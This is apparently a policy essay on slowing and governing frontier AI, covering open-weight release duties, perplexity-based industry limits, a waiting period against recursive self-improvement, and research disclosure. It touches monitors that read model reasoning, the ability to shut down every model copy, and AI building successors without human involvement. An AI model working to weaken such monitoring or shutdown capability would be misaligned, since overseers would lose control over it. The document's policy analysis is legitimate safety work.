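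According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), it was easier to track a few developers and roughly predict what their next models could do when pretraining runs kept getting larger. If cheaper models catch up by using more inference, a list of the biggest spenders will miss some of the agents that matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan partly address this problem, because they do not want rules on companies to entirely replace rules on models and uses. They also think the main task for now is to let policymakers learn what the risks are, and the largest firms are the best place to start.

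### Duties attached to the release of weights

A developer controls every copy of a model until it publishes the weights, after which it controls only its own. A duty that applies at release therefore affects every party that later runs the agent, including those who run it at home and never appear in any host's records.

SB 1047 came close to such a duty. It would have required developers to have the ability to shut down a model completely before training it, if the model was above the threshold. The bill would also have required safety plans and reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or damage of more than $500 million. California's governor vetoed it. Osogami notes that people in the field had questioned whether its requirements were technically feasible. A developer could not meet a duty to shut down every copy of an open-weight model, so such a duty would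 in effect prohibit publishing one.

A duty to test before release is less drastic, but the test has to be stricter than for a closed model. If a closed model fails on its 5,000th run, the company operating it can withdraw it the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. The developer also can't forecast total use, since people may run the model for years. Under the calculation above, the required test grows with the number of runs. The developer can show only that failures are rarer than some stated rate, and its test would not cover copies that others later fine-tune or connect to new tools.

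Release duties could reduce the benefits of open weights. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues mention a letter led by NVIDIA that defended open-weight models in the name of open science, which they call a valuable goal. They add that developers of both open and closed models disclose very little about how they build them. A release duty limited to testing and disclosure would preserve more of the scientific value than one that required control over every copy.

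### Pachocki's common limits based on perplexity

In November 2026, the heads of research and management at two leading AI companies proposed ways to slow the whole industry. In the first proposal, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggests that developers agree not to pass certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone might be a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

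Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in the text, the model gives every possible next token a probability. If the tokens that actually come next receive the probabilities q₁, q₂, …, q_N, then

log-perplexity = −(ln q₁ + ln q₂ + … + ln q_N) / N,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower is better.

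OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of their training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, models below 0.8 developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics, and one at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems. He expects more abilities to emerge between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he has not said where the first limit should lie or when it should begin.

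Perplexity is a property of the model's weights, so it is the same whether one party runs the model or a thousand do, and no one needs to find the parties to enforce a limit on it. For the same reason, it does not measure what people do with the model. In the invented example, making 1,000 runs raises the chance of solving the task from 0.1 to 63 per cent, but the perplexity does not change. Pachocki himself lists as a weakness that reasoning at length makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

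In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity scores in OpenAI's own figures, although the models were almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training and from reasoning, so a limit on perplexity alone would have captured almost none of it.

Comparing companies is difficult too. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total surprise (the sum of −ln q) of 900. If one divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,200, their average surprise per token is 0.90 and 0.75, respectively.

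Dividing the total by the length of the passage in bytes would remove this difference. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested such a measure when he published a score for his company's MAI-2 Base. The model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, and the two companies' figures were directly comparable because the model also used OpenAI's way of dividing text. Developers would still need a shared test that none of them could train on. OpenAI lent Microsoft its test by special arrangement, and a test that every developer held would not stay secret for long.

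*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) adds the mathematical objection that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. Suppose there are two possible tokens. One model always gives the right token a probability of 0.51, so its best guess is always right, but its log-perplexity is 0.67. Another gives the right token 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.1 the tenth time. Its best guess is wrong a tenth of the time, yet it has a better (lower) log-perplexity of 0.24, because much of the score depends on confidence.

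Still, Ajeya Cotra of METR supports perplexity as a natural basis for limits. A compute threshold loses its meaning as developers learn to get more from each FLOP, but perplexity directly reflects such improvements in pretraining. A perplexity limit would work best alongside tests that give the finished agent plenty of inference, and Pachocki's phrase "other measurements" leaves room for them. However, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises the question of whether rivals and developers of open-weight models would accept a common cap. If even one popular open-weight model were released beyond the cap, every party could use it.

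### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is concerned with how quickly AI might come to build its own successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside companies, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. Full recursive self-improvement means that an AI system builds a better one without human involvement.

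Under the speed limit described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, a frontier company would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to advance its next ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. To control the overall pace, Amodei would rather block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching progress in safety than cap compute, but he proposes no values for those thresholds. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which may grow over time.

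A wait has a clear advantage over a shared allowance of compute because companies can follow it without knowing about each other. If ten companies each have to wait 60 days, the period stays the same length as more join. But the rule depends on what a run is for, so someone has to distinguish runs that advance the next model from safety work. Evaluators on the premises could do this inside a company, but they could not do it across thousands of outside users. Amodei would also exempt smaller companies. If a frontier company sold access to its new model during the wait, these smaller companies could immediately use it to improve their own models, and the frontier company might learn from whatever they published.

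The delay may be short. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the forecast, a 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37, because companies kept doing research with the previous AI model, which was only slightly behind. In September Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. Even if the delay kept growing at 2.1 days for each day of waiting, gaining a year would require a wait of almost six months. The delay estimates depend on one speculative model, but the mechanism is plausible.

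Other critics think the whole plan is too weak. Common Dreams quotes Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI as saying that nothing in it would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, two researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can yet reliably judge a model's future dangers, so case-by-case approval might only give dangerous work official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI likes many of the proposals but does not believe Anthropic will lobby for them, because the one federal bill it has supported included none of them.

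Amodei argues that a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian countries might then build powerful AI first. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes with approval passages in which Amodei calls for federal law rather than reliance on companies' good will. He wants that law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have complied with it. Liability is useful when many parties run the same agent because a court can start from an accident and trace who was at fault without first totalling everyone's use, but it cannot help after an accident that nobody survives.

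AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favours limiting risk itself, as estimated for each company by independent assessors. For example, a company might be required to cause less than a 1 per cent risk of human extinction per month. This avoids using an imperfect substitute such as compute, but the total risk still grows with the number of companies. If ten companies each stay just below 1 per cent, and their risks are independent, the combined risk is nearly 10 per cent a month. A limit on society's total risk would have to be divided among the companies, much like a cap on total compute.

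### Making automated research visible

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy research organisation, are not sure that slowing AI down would do more good than harm. They and their colleagues recommend preparations that would be worth making even if the danger turned out to be small. The first is to give the government and the public a clearer view of how far AI companies have automated their own research. They want companies to publish, among other things, how well AI performs particular research tasks, how much of the work it already does, and what goes wrong.

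Fist and colleagues would make only some of this disclosure compulsory. They think laws should protect whistleblowers and require companies to disclose how they manage the risks, how they report incidents and how they want their models to behave. Companies should share the scientific information voluntarily. One objection is that sharing it would benefit competitors and China, but Fist and colleagues think most leading companies already know the general technical trends. They accept that it is better to disclose some breakthroughs only to the government.

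Two US bills from 2026 would require part of this. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to explain publicly how they consider risk before using a model internally, send the Department of Commerce regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of that use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would extend reporting to models that a company uses only internally, including some with a demonstrated ability to speed up or automate AI research.

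Incident reports are most informative where one company makes all the runs. If a laboratory reports three incidents in 40,000 runs (invented figures), the regulator can estimate a rate. For an agent that strangers run on their own machines, the same three incidents might come from a thousand runs or a billion, and the developer may hear of them only from the news. But even without a run count, a report of one serious failure can lead to a warning that reaches every party, including those no regulator could have found.
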